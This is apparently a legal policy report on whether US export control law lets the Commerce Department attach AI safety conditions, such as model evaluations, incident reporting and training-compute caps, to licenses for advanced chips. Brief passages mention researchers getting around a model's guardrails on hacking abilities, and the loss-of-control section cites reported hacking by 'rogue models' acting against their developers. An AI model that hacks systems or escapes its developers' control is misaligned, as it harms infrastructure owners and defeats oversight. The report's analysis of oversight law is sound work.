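# Can US export control law require AI safety measures from buyers of American chips?

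## When a chip export needs a US license

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods and technology may go to which buyers abroad. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. A government that can refuse a sale can also allow it with conditions. So far, the conditions for AI chips have mostly aimed to keep them from reaching China or smugglers. Conditions might also promote AI safety by requiring a foreign data center to evaluate the models its customers build, report accidents, or keep training runs below a set size. Whether US law allows such conditions depends first on whether the sale needs the government's permission.

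The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1753 of the act authorizes the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, according to BIS's July 2026 rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. BIS's detailed rules for these transactions are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR Parts 730 to 774.

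The EAR can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, in Taiwan. The EAR still cover it under the foreign direct product rule because its production depends on US technology. BIS rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of this rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

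BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's authority therefore comes from the movement of the chips, not from what a customer later computes on them. The main exception is 15 CFR 744.24, a November 2026 control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

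### Licenses, exceptions and standing authorizations

An exporter normally looks up the item on the Commerce Control List and then checks the destination. BIS publishes a Country Chart that shows which reasons for control require a license for each destination. Advanced chips are in entry 3A090 of the list, and computers that contain them are in entry 4A090. Each entry has a class for more powerful items, ".a", and one for less powerful items, ".b". BIS measures chip power by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the ".a" class, and the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The official reason for controlling these chips is regional stability, and eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* lists the destinations that require a license for them.

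When the EAR require a license, the exporter has several lawful ways to ship. The usual way is to apply for an individual license. BIS reviews the transaction and grants or refuses the license, and it can attach conditions to a license it grants.

Any exporter who meets the terms of a license exception, which BIS publishes in the EAR, may ship without applying for a license. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes one example, License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization. It covers a range of sensitive goods for favored destinations, but the parties must satisfy requirements on eligibility, certification, notification and recordkeeping. An exporter who ships under the exception without meeting all of these requirements does so without authorization.

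A standing authorization lies in between. BIS vets a recipient once, and suppliers can then ship to it repeatedly. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created one such authorization, the Data Center Validated End User program (Data Center VEU), for "preapproved trusted end users" that run data centers in specified countries.

All of these presuppose a license requirement, so the first legal limit on any safety measure is that BIS can impose it as a condition only where the EAR require the exporter to get permission to ship. BIS officials could ask a data center in Germany to evaluate its tenants' models, for example, but the data center could decline and still receive its chips.

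### Which destinations need a license

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D is for countries that raise particular concerns, with a column for each: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and a US arms embargo (D:5). China is in D:5. Group A includes allies, partners and members of export control regimes. Two of its columns, A:5 and A:6, matter for chips because a listing in either can cancel the effect of a listing in Group D.

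For almost two years the written rule for AI chips differed from the one that BIS enforced. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export ".a" chips to any country. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS still required licenses for exports to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. It also still required them for exports to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. The headquarters requirement dates from November 2023. Exporters were unsure whether it still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

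The written rule changed on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. (It uses "super intelligence" in place of the earlier rules' "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.) The rule rescinds the worldwide requirement and, in Morrison Foerster's summary, restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also adds five countries outside Group D by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added them because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

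For the five added countries, but not for Group D, the rule requires no license when the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file reports instead. A supplier that ships H100s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia therefore has to report but needs no license, while the same shipment to a Malaysian-owned site needs one. The reporting duty falls on whoever moves the chips, not on the data center as such. The rule is still a useful precedent for a drafter because BIS asks for information in exchange for relief from a license requirement.

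The November measure is an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters while BIS takes public comments until January 19, 2027. The list of destinations could still change.

| Who receives H100-class chips | License needed since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|
| Recipients in D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, such as China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Yes, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, as Israel is |
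| Recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, except US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting |
| UAE government agencies and companies on BIS's approved list | No |
| Other recipients in the UAE | Yes under the July 2026 rule; the November repeal makes the current wording of § 742.6 decisive |
| Companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, in any foreign country | Yes |
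| Most other recipients elsewhere, such as in Germany, Japan, India or Kenya | No |

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

For safety conditions, these distinctions matter most in the Gulf, because operators there are buying American chips on a large scale and several Gulf governments have close ties to the United States.

An H100 for a Saudi data center needs a license, even if the Saudi state owns the operator and even if the customers are American. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Saudi Arabia in Group D for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and does not list it in Group A. The missile technology listing, D:4, is enough to require a license. The same is true for Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar.

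The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had the same two marks until July 10, 2026, when BIS removed both and moved the country into A:5. Most A:5 countries can receive chips without a license. Under the July rule in the Federal Register, however, a shipment to the UAE still needs a license unless the ultimate consignee and every end user appear in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The list covers UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

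The limits of this list leave BIS a good deal of leverage. Government agencies qualify, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do not. G42 and Core42 lose their places automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, though Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. MGX, another Emirati company, still has to apply for licenses, but BIS promised to look favorably on its applications.

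Other companies can apply to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS has 30 days to decide, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), and it weighs national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. Once a company is on the list, its suppliers no longer need individual licenses, so BIS can't use those licenses to add new terms. A drafter who wants something from such a company would do best to ask for it before BIS approves the company.

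The November rule may have left a gap in the controls on the UAE. In July, BIS controlled chip exports to the UAE in two ways. For the weaker ".b" chips, it named the country in § 742.6. For the stronger ".a" chips, which include the H100, it continued to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement against the UAE. The November rule repealed that requirement, and the UAE is no longer in Group D and is not one of the five added countries. Unless the amended § 742.6 also names the UAE for ".a" chips, an unlisted Emirati buyer would need a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this. Any condition for an Emirati recipient depends on the wording of § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), so drafters should check it first.

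### Destinations beyond the reach of a condition

An H100 can be exported to most of the world without a US license. This covers the rest of Group A:5, which includes most of Western Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia, and many countries with no special status, such as Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and the Philippines. BIS cannot attach a safety condition to an ordinary sale in these countries, or to a sale within the United States, which is not an export. A developer that trains its models in Texas is therefore outside the system.

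Some transactions in these countries need a license because of who is involved. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs one, and a German data center that rents on a large scale to Chinese customers may need one too. Part 744 of the EAR further controls particular users and uses, even for recipients on the UAE list. But an Italian or Indian data center with no such connections can buy chips without asking BIS for anything.

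This gap lets some operators avoid license conditions. The headquarters test covers only companies from D:5 countries and Macau, so it does not apply to Saudi companies. A Saudi operator that disliked the terms of a license for Riyadh could put the same chips in a data center in Italy or Kenya without a license. Moving is expensive and slow, and many Gulf projects are meant to build computing capacity at home, so a light condition would probably not make operators move, but a heavy one might.

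BIS chose this boundary, however, and can move it. The Secretary's power to designate more countries is meant for such changes, although BIS wrote it with diversion in mind, not AI safety. The AI Diffusion Rule went much further, with a license requirement that covered the whole world on paper. Politics seems to limit BIS more than the law does, since BIS never enforced that requirement. By July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, as Morgan Lewis reported.

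### Safety conditions and security conditions

BIS already attaches demanding terms to chip exports. The Federal Register of January 15, 2026 sets out its terms for selling certain advanced chips to China. The recipient must screen its customers rigorously so that no unauthorized party gets remote access. The seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. In the UAE, companies have built compliance programs around US demands for physical security, cybersecurity and protection against diversion, according to Morgan Lewis.

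The customer screening and the Emirati programs are security conditions, meant to guard against diversion, theft or use by a barred party. The cap on volume has a different aim, which is to protect American buyers' supply. The November rule is also a security measure. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to prevent buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A safety condition, by contrast, requires evaluations of AI models, reports of incidents or a limit on training runs, and it applies even when every chip is where it should be and the United States is willing to supply every user.

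Security conditions and safety conditions can look alike in practice. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) is a security condition, while a duty to report that a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers is a safety condition. The operator might send both reports to the same office on the same form. Similarly, a cap on training runs serves security if it applies only to Chinese tenants, because it keeps computing power from a rival, but serves safety if it applies to all tenants, because it limits what anyone may build. The distinction matters legally because BIS has long experience with security conditions and can tie them directly to its reasons for controlling chips. The connection is less obvious for safety conditions, and BIS would have to argue for it.

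### A Gulf data center and three conditions

A hypothetical case makes the problem concrete. A data center operator in the Gulf applies, through its supplier, for 20,000 chips of Nvidia H100 class. It will not train models itself. It will rent the chips to model developers, none of them from China or another D:5 country. The operator is in Saudi Arabia, or it is an Emirati company that still needs a license, so BIS is free to refuse. BIS is inclined to approve the application and considers three conditions:

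- Someone must evaluate each model trained in the data center before its deployment.
- The operator must report serious incidents to BIS.
- No one may train a model there with more than 10^26 FLOP unless BIS approves. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, the usual unit for the computing that goes into training.

The size of the order is realistic. With their servers, 20,000 H100s would draw roughly 26 megawatts. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity in October 2026, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The training limit would also constrain the buyer somewhat. If all 20,000 chips trained one model at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little under five months.

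The case is hard because the operator holds the chips while its tenants build the models. The license would cover a shipment to the operator. A developer that rents computing power from the operator has not applied for a license and, under BIS's long-standing view of remote access, normally does not need one. The operator would have to impose the evaluation duty and the training limit on its tenants through its rental contracts, and it would learn of many incidents only if tenants reported them.

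## Which AI safety aims count as grounds for export controls

BIS can refuse the Gulf operator's 20,000 chips only for a reason that Congress has accepted. In section 4812 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress told the President to control exports "in order to carry out" the policy in section 4811. Refusals and license conditions must therefore both serve a purpose in section 4811. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, counted the EAR among the more promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI. But Congress wrote section 4811 in 2018 and did not mention AI in it, so a safety condition is lawful only if its aim fits a purpose that the section does include.

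### The purposes in section 4811

Paragraph (1) contains two broad grounds for export controls. The United States may restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country in a way that harms US national security. It may also restrict items when this is necessary to significantly advance its foreign policy or to meet its "declared international obligations".

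Paragraph (2) is more specific. Its subparagraph (A) covers the release of items "for use in" five kinds of activity:

- the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which under ECRA include biological weapons, or of conventional weapons
- the acquisition of destabilizing numbers or types of conventional weapons
- terrorism
- military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies
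- "activities undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure"

People do all of these things on purpose. That will matter for AI accidents.

The other aims in paragraph (2) are broader. Export controls may be used to preserve US military superiority (B), strengthen the defense industry (C) and help American forces operate with NATO and other close allies (F). They may also be used to carry out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" (D), and "obligations and commitments" in international "agreements and arrangements" (E).

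Subparagraph (E) is looser than the "declared international obligations" of paragraph (1). Congress gave the multilateral export control regimes as an example in (E), and those are political understandings, not treaties. A memorandum in which the United States and a Gulf government each promised to have powerful models evaluated might therefore be enough to bring an evaluation duty under (E). A drafter should try to get such a memorandum if there is time.

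### Necessity, cost and tailoring

Congress attached limits to these purposes. The first limit, in the opening words of paragraph (1), is that the government should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for the two broad grounds. BIS can argue that a condition is milder than a refusal and so easier to justify. This argument is strong if BIS would otherwise have refused. In the Gulf case, though, BIS is inclined to approve, so the condition is an added restriction, and BIS has to explain what harm would result from selling the chips without it.

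Paragraph (3) treats American leadership in science and technology as part of national security. BIS must continually evaluate how its controls affect that leadership and the competitiveness of American companies, and apply the findings when it imposes controls. Paragraph (6) adds that unilateral US controls tend to work poorly when buyers can easily get the item from foreign sources. A burdensome safety condition is therefore harder to defend if a Gulf operator could buy comparable chips from a non-American supplier.

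Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that these economic considerations restrain ECRA's power. She thinks that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when the government runs them efficiently, and that any new AI controls should be narrow. She relies on section 4817's test for emerging technologies, which covers foreign development of the technology, the effect of controls on American development, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. The test doesn't formally govern every condition on a chip license, but a government reviewer would probably ask much the same questions.

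The duty to consider the economy can also support conditions such as the cap on chip shipments to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Congress also said that national security controls should focus on "core technologies" and other items that could pose a serious threat. The H100 is plausibly a core technology, but a condition on its export could still be too broad. A duty to evaluate every model trained in the data center would include a small model that sorts customer complaints for a bank, and BIS would struggle to connect that model to a serious national security threat. BIS could more easily make that connection if the duty covered only models capable enough to help with weapons or hacking.

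Under paragraph (11), BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in paragraphs (1) to (10). Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every export control. Refusing chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory, for example, does not help NATO forces operate together, which is one of the objectives. A more workable reading is that BIS must pursue at least one of the listed objectives and take the others into account, including cost and tailoring. Even on that reading, BIS cannot add AI safety to the list as a separate objective.

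### Changji Esquel and the foreign-policy purposes

The leading case on how far the listed purposes extend involves Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which generally bars companies on it from receiving US exports. The department had concluded that Changji used forced labor by members of Muslim minority groups. Changji disputed this and petitioned the department for relief, but it stayed on the list.

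Changji and its parent company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to block the listing during the case. The trial court refused. In July 2022, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, with Judge Katsas (2022) writing for a three-judge panel.

Changji had a respectable textual argument that the Secretary of Commerce could list a company only for the purposes in section 4811(2)(A). In section 4813(a)(2), Congress told the Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who pose a threat, and it tied that list to the policy in section 4811(2)(A), which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and infrastructure. Human rights appear only in subparagraph (D).

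The court relied instead on section 4813(a)(16), which allows the Secretary to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the act, provided that the law does not otherwise prohibit it. Protecting human rights is one of the act's purposes under (D), so an action that protects them carries out the act. The court agreed that (a)(2) did not authorize a human-rights listing, but found that it did not forbid one. Changji's lawyers had also conceded at oral argument that ECRA would probably let the Secretary create a separate list of human-rights abusers, which made it hard to argue that the law prohibited using the existing list.

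Changji then argued that Congress, by naming some purposes for the list, had excluded the rest. Katsas, quoting an earlier case, called this kind of inference "a feeble helper in an administrative setting". The company also pointed to a pending bill that would have added serious human-rights abuses to (2)(A), which seemed pointless if the Secretary already had the power. The court replied that the bill would still turn a permission into a duty, and that an unenacted bill is not reliable evidence of what an existing law means. This second point could help BIS if a challenger to a safety condition cited similar material, such as a 2024 bill in Congress that included testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from advanced AI.

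BIS would have one legal advantage with a chip license that it lacked against Changji. Congress tied the Entity List to section 4811(2)(A) of the U.S. Code, but section 4813(a)(5), which lets the Secretary require licenses and attach conditions to them, doesn't mention that provision. BIS could therefore consider foreign-policy purposes in a license decision without relying on the residual power in section 4813(a)(16).

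But the court held only that Changji was unlikely to win under a standard that requires a challenger to show that an agency broke a clear and mandatory limit in its statute. It did not review the evidence of forced labor, rule on the company's separate due process claim, or hold that the department's interpretation was the best one. The court also didn't mention paragraph (11), although forced labor in a Chinese mill is as unrelated to NATO as a chip sale is.

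*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) reports that BIS added human rights to its Entity List rules in 2023. In *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous. Moloney expects courts to keep accepting a broad view of "national security" under ECRA, but advises officials to cite the specific provision behind each decision. The article does not address "foreign policy", the ground a general AI safety condition would need most.

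### Whether AI safety stands as well as human rights

Subparagraph (D) mentions human rights and democracy after the word "including", so they are examples. Congress cannot have thought that they were the whole of US foreign policy. A goal that Congress did not name can therefore qualify, which helps BIS.

But when BIS acts for AI safety, it must first show that AI safety is part of US foreign policy. It doesn't have to show this for human rights, because Congress has already settled the question. A challenger could add that general words take their meaning from the words around them, and that human rights and democracy concern how governments treat people, not how companies test software. The challenger could also cite the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not hide "elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it doesn't use vague language to make large changes to a regulatory scheme,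 as a worldwide system of AI oversight would.

So AI safety as a general aim is a weaker legal basis for export controls than human rights. Some specific AI risks are a stronger one. If BIS attaches a condition to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons, for example, it relies on subparagraph (2)(A), whose purposes Changji accepted as valid.

A safety condition probably does not legally require a published statement of policy from the President or the State Department, but a drafter would be unwise to go without one. In paragraph (1), "declared" modifies "international obligations" and not "foreign policy", which suggests that the policy need not be declared. Still, BIS can only "further significantly" a policy that exists, and judges who defer to the executive on foreign affairs need an executive judgment to defer to. Before its human-rights listings, the Commerce Department made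 such a judgment public. It began to state in 2012 that human-rights abuses were contrary to US interests, and it listed the first companies on that basis in 2019.

### What current US policy covers

The closest thing to such a statement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order sets a US policy of hardening information systems against external threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and cultivating American AI capabilities. It also directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers of the most capable models can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order helps support a condition about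 hacking or theft, but it contains nothing about loss of control over AI systems or harm to consumers.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models, and a challenger would quote that sentence. The third condition in the Gulf case, under which a tenant needs BIS's approval for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, looks a lot like preclearance. BIS would have a good legal answer, because the disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. But an order with this disclaimer is poor evidence that US foreign policy favors such limits.

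Other statements put more weight on selling American technology and leading in AI. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), links American leadership in AI to national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". When BIS announced its November 2026 chip rule, it said the United States was committed to the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. By contrast, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule as offering advanced chips to buyers willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". The government has abandoned that rule's worldwide requirement, so a drafter can cite the rule only as past policy.

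The Commerce Department's actions in June 2026 complicate this picture. The AI company Anthropic had released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and researchers had reportedly found a way around the guardrails that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to them. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners because he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to his letter, quoted in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026). Four days later,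 the department lifted the controls on both models.

In this case, the department made an export decision depend on how safe a model was, and it did not rely on foreign policy grounds. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two grounds: the power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about the risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw a factual basis for the concern about military intelligence but no precedent for using it to justify a license requirement for every foreign person worldwide. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

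No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm's article, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The episode is evidence of what the Commerce Department believes it may do, but only weak evidence of what the law allows.

### Five aims, from strongest to weakest

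| Aim of the condition | Closest ground in the statute | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent theft of model weights | Military potential; military superiority; unauthorized technology transfers | Strong |
| Prevent help with biological weapons | Weapons of mass destruction; terrorism | Strong, if the condition is narrow |
| Prevent AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Fairly strong |
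| Prevent loss of control over an AI system | Foreign policy; national security in general | Weak without a declared policy |
| Prevent ordinary consumer harm | None | Very weak |

**Theft of model weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights gets what the chips produced without needing as many chips. If the Chinese military could copy a powerful model out of a Gulf data center, refusing to sell it chips would achieve little. Preventing theft therefore fits the military grounds in section 4811, and section 4812 separately requires the President to protect American technological advances from unauthorized transfers to foreigners. Executive Order 14409 also names theft. The best objection is that a Saudi developer's own model is not an American advance. BIS can still rely on military potential, because a model acquired by a hostile army is the same threat whoever built it. This aim comes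 first because it is closest to what export controls have always done. For the same reason, it supports a security condition more than a safety condition.

**Biological weapons.** Of the aims that are properly about safety, preventing the spread of biological weapons has the strongest support in the statute's text. Congress listed weapons of mass destruction in (2)(A), and in section 4813 it required licenses for Americans' activities that may support the development of biological weapons anywhere. An article in Just Security argues that dangerous technical information poses the same proliferation risk whether it comes from a chatbot or a leaked document, and that tests by the Law Reform Institute show the problem is real.

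The objection is that the link between the chips and any weapon is too indirect. The operator rents chips to a developer, the developer trains a general model, and a stranger later asks the model about pathogens. It is a stretch to say that BIS released the chips "for use in" proliferation. If so indirect a link were enough, almost any computer would qualify. BIS's best reply is that only very large clusters can train models with weapons-related abilities, and that an evaluation is how anyone would find out whether a particular model has them. That reply justifies a test for those abilities, but not a general audit.

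**Cyberattacks on infrastructure.** The declared policy is stronger here than for biological weapons, but the statutory text is weaker. Congress wrote about activities undertaken "specifically" to disrupt infrastructure, which describes an attacker and not a company that trains a good coding model. Such a model also helps defenders. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate, so a condition that kept capable models off the market could work against the policy it relies on. It may be telling that Lutnick's letter, which was about hacking abilities, relied on military intelligence instead of critical infrastructure. Even so, an evaluation of whether a model can carry out an attack is clearly linked to a harm that Congress named.

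**Loss of control.** The 2026 International AI Safety Report puts loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, separate from deliberate misuse, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Loss of control is hard to fit under (2)(A) because everything listed there is something people do with an item, and an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes is not a use that anyone intended.

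A court that took a broad view of national security could accept preventing loss of control as grounds for export controls. Paragraph (8) calls for a control system flexible enough "to address new threats in the future". An AI system that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether or not a person told it to, and the Center for American Progress notes that companies have recently disclosed numerous incidents of hacking by rogue models. But BIS would be relying on the court to take that broad view, or on a foreign policy that the government has not announced. BIS would do better to require tests of whether a model can hack or help make weapons, including when it acts on its own. These tests would cover much of what makes loss of control dangerous, and BIS could justify them under (2)(A).

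**Consumer harm.** A chatbot that gives bad financial advice or mishandles personal data is a matter for consumer law, which section 4811 doesn't address. Paragraph (3) also counts against any burden on American sales that lacks a security purpose. The best argument for BIS is that some harms to individuals are also human-rights abuses. If a tenant built a system to track and detain a religious minority, BIS could act under (D), and *Changji Esquel* would support its position. Ordinary product defects are far less serious than that. If BIS put consumer protection into the same condition as tests for biological weapons, it would weaken its argument that the condition was necessary, and the consumer protection part would be the easiest to challenge.

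## What conditions the Commerce Department can attach to a license

BIS needs both a lawful aim and a power to pursue that aim through a license. Congress listed the Commerce Department's powers in section 4813(a) of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. Four of the subsection's sixteen paragraphs matter for safety conditions.

### The four powers in section 4813(a)

Paragraph (5), the main one, directs the Secretary of Commerce to require licenses or other authorizations for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items. Under subparagraph (A), this includes "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" with respect to those licenses. BIS can therefore attach conditions, and they can bind the Gulf operator even though the applicant is normally the American exporter. Congress left open what a condition may be about,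 since paragraph (5) lists neither permitted nor forbidden subjects.

Paragraph (7) lets the Secretary require "measures for compliance with the export controls established under this subchapter". Such measures need a valid control to support, so BIS couldn't use paragraph (7) alone to make a data center test its tenants' models. But if BIS has validly limited what the chips may be used for, it can use paragraph (7) to require ways of checking compliance, such as usage logs, a compliance officer or an outside auditor.

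Under paragraph (8), the Secretary can demand information from US and foreign persons "as is necessary to carry out this subchapter". Congress did not tie this power to licenses, so on its face it would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) question a chip owner that has never needed one. The main limit is that the information must be necessary. If a model run by a data center's tenant helped someone work on a pathogen, a report of that would help BIS decide whether the data center should keep receiving chips. BIS would have little apparent use for a report that a chatbot gave bad tax advice. As BIS acknowledged in its January 2026 rule on chips for China, the Paperwork Reduction Act also bars penalties for ignoring a covered information request that does not display a valid control number from the White House budget office. A new standing form for incident reports would probably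 need such a number.

Paragraph (16) is the residual power that the D.C. Circuit relied on in *Changji Esquel*. If a court held that a condition did not fit paragraph (5), BIS could rely on paragraph (16) instead. But BIS can't use it to add new subjects to the act, because it must still be carrying out something Congress included there.

### How a condition gets into a license

Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, sets the procedure. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must take one of several steps, such as approving it, announcing that it intends to deny it, or referring it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State take a particular interest in items controlled for regional stability, which include advanced chips. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend denying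 the application or approving it "with or without conditions or riders". Any of these departments could therefore propose a safety condition for the Gulf operator, and the others could object.

If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs. Both bodies decide by majority vote. The last appeal is to the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, but the clock can stop while BIS asks the applicant to accept proposed conditions or while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the items.

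A department that recommends denial must cite the statute and the regulation behind its recommendation. Part 750 has no matching rule for a department that recommends a condition, so a condition could pass through the whole process without anyone writing down its legal basis. This hardly matters for a routine security condition, since everyone knows the basis, but the drafter of a safety condition should put the basis in the file even though Part 750 doesn't require it.

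Part 750 also shapes who has to do what:

- The licensee, normally the exporter, answers for every term except those that BIS directs at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing about the conditions that apply to them and, if the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment.
- BIS can direct a term at the recipient. Part 750 gives the example of "a reporting requirement that must be made by the ultimate consignee", which is close to what an incident-reporting condition would be.
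- Tenants are harder to reach. The duty to pass on conditions concerns the parties on the license, and a developer that rents computing power a year later may not be among them. Besides relying on the operator's rental contracts, BIS could have the applicant name large tenants as end users.

Even a license without conditions covers only the items, parties and end uses that the applicant described. If an exporter described the planned use as commercial cloud computing with no training run above 10^26 FLOP, that limit would be part of the license. BIS could suggest this wording during its review. The same statutory question would arise, but the applicant would have a weak basis for objecting to its own description.

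According to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*, BIS revised its standard license language to remove conditions that merely repeat requirements already in the EAR. A safety condition would at least not be redundant in this way, since the EAR contain no general duty to evaluate AI models.

Under section 750.7(i), exporters and foreign recipients are no longer bound by a license condition once the items become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license, though they remain liable for earlier violations. Suppose BIS approved the Saudi data center with all three safety conditions and a year later gave Saudi Arabia the status that the UAE received in July 2026, with the operator on the approved list. The conditions would lapse even for chips already running in Riyadh. To make the duties last, a drafter should also put them in a contract or an agreement between governments that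 does not depend on the license requirement.

BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. It could use this power to add a condition after issuing a license, although threatening to suspend or revoke the license is much more effective while the operator is still waiting for chips.

### Two readings of the power

On the broad reading, BIS may grant a license on any terms that serve a purpose in section 4811, because it could have refused the license altogether. The buyer can decline the terms, and a buyer who accepts them is better off than if BIS had refused the license. The text gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "conditions or restrictions" without qualification, but in section 4815(c) it expressly barred BIS from charging a fee for considering an application, which suggests that it knew how to exclude a term when it wanted to. The procedure in Part 750 also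 fits this reading, because when BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant which modifications or restrictions, if any, would allow it to reconsider.

On the narrow reading, a condition must concern the item itself, its location, its users or its end use. This reading relies on the rest of paragraph (5), where Congress placed the power to set conditions. The paragraph is about licenses "for exports, reexports, and in-country transfers of controlled items", and conditions must be "with respect to" those licenses. A term that has nothing to do with the chips is hard to describe as "with respect to" a license to export them.

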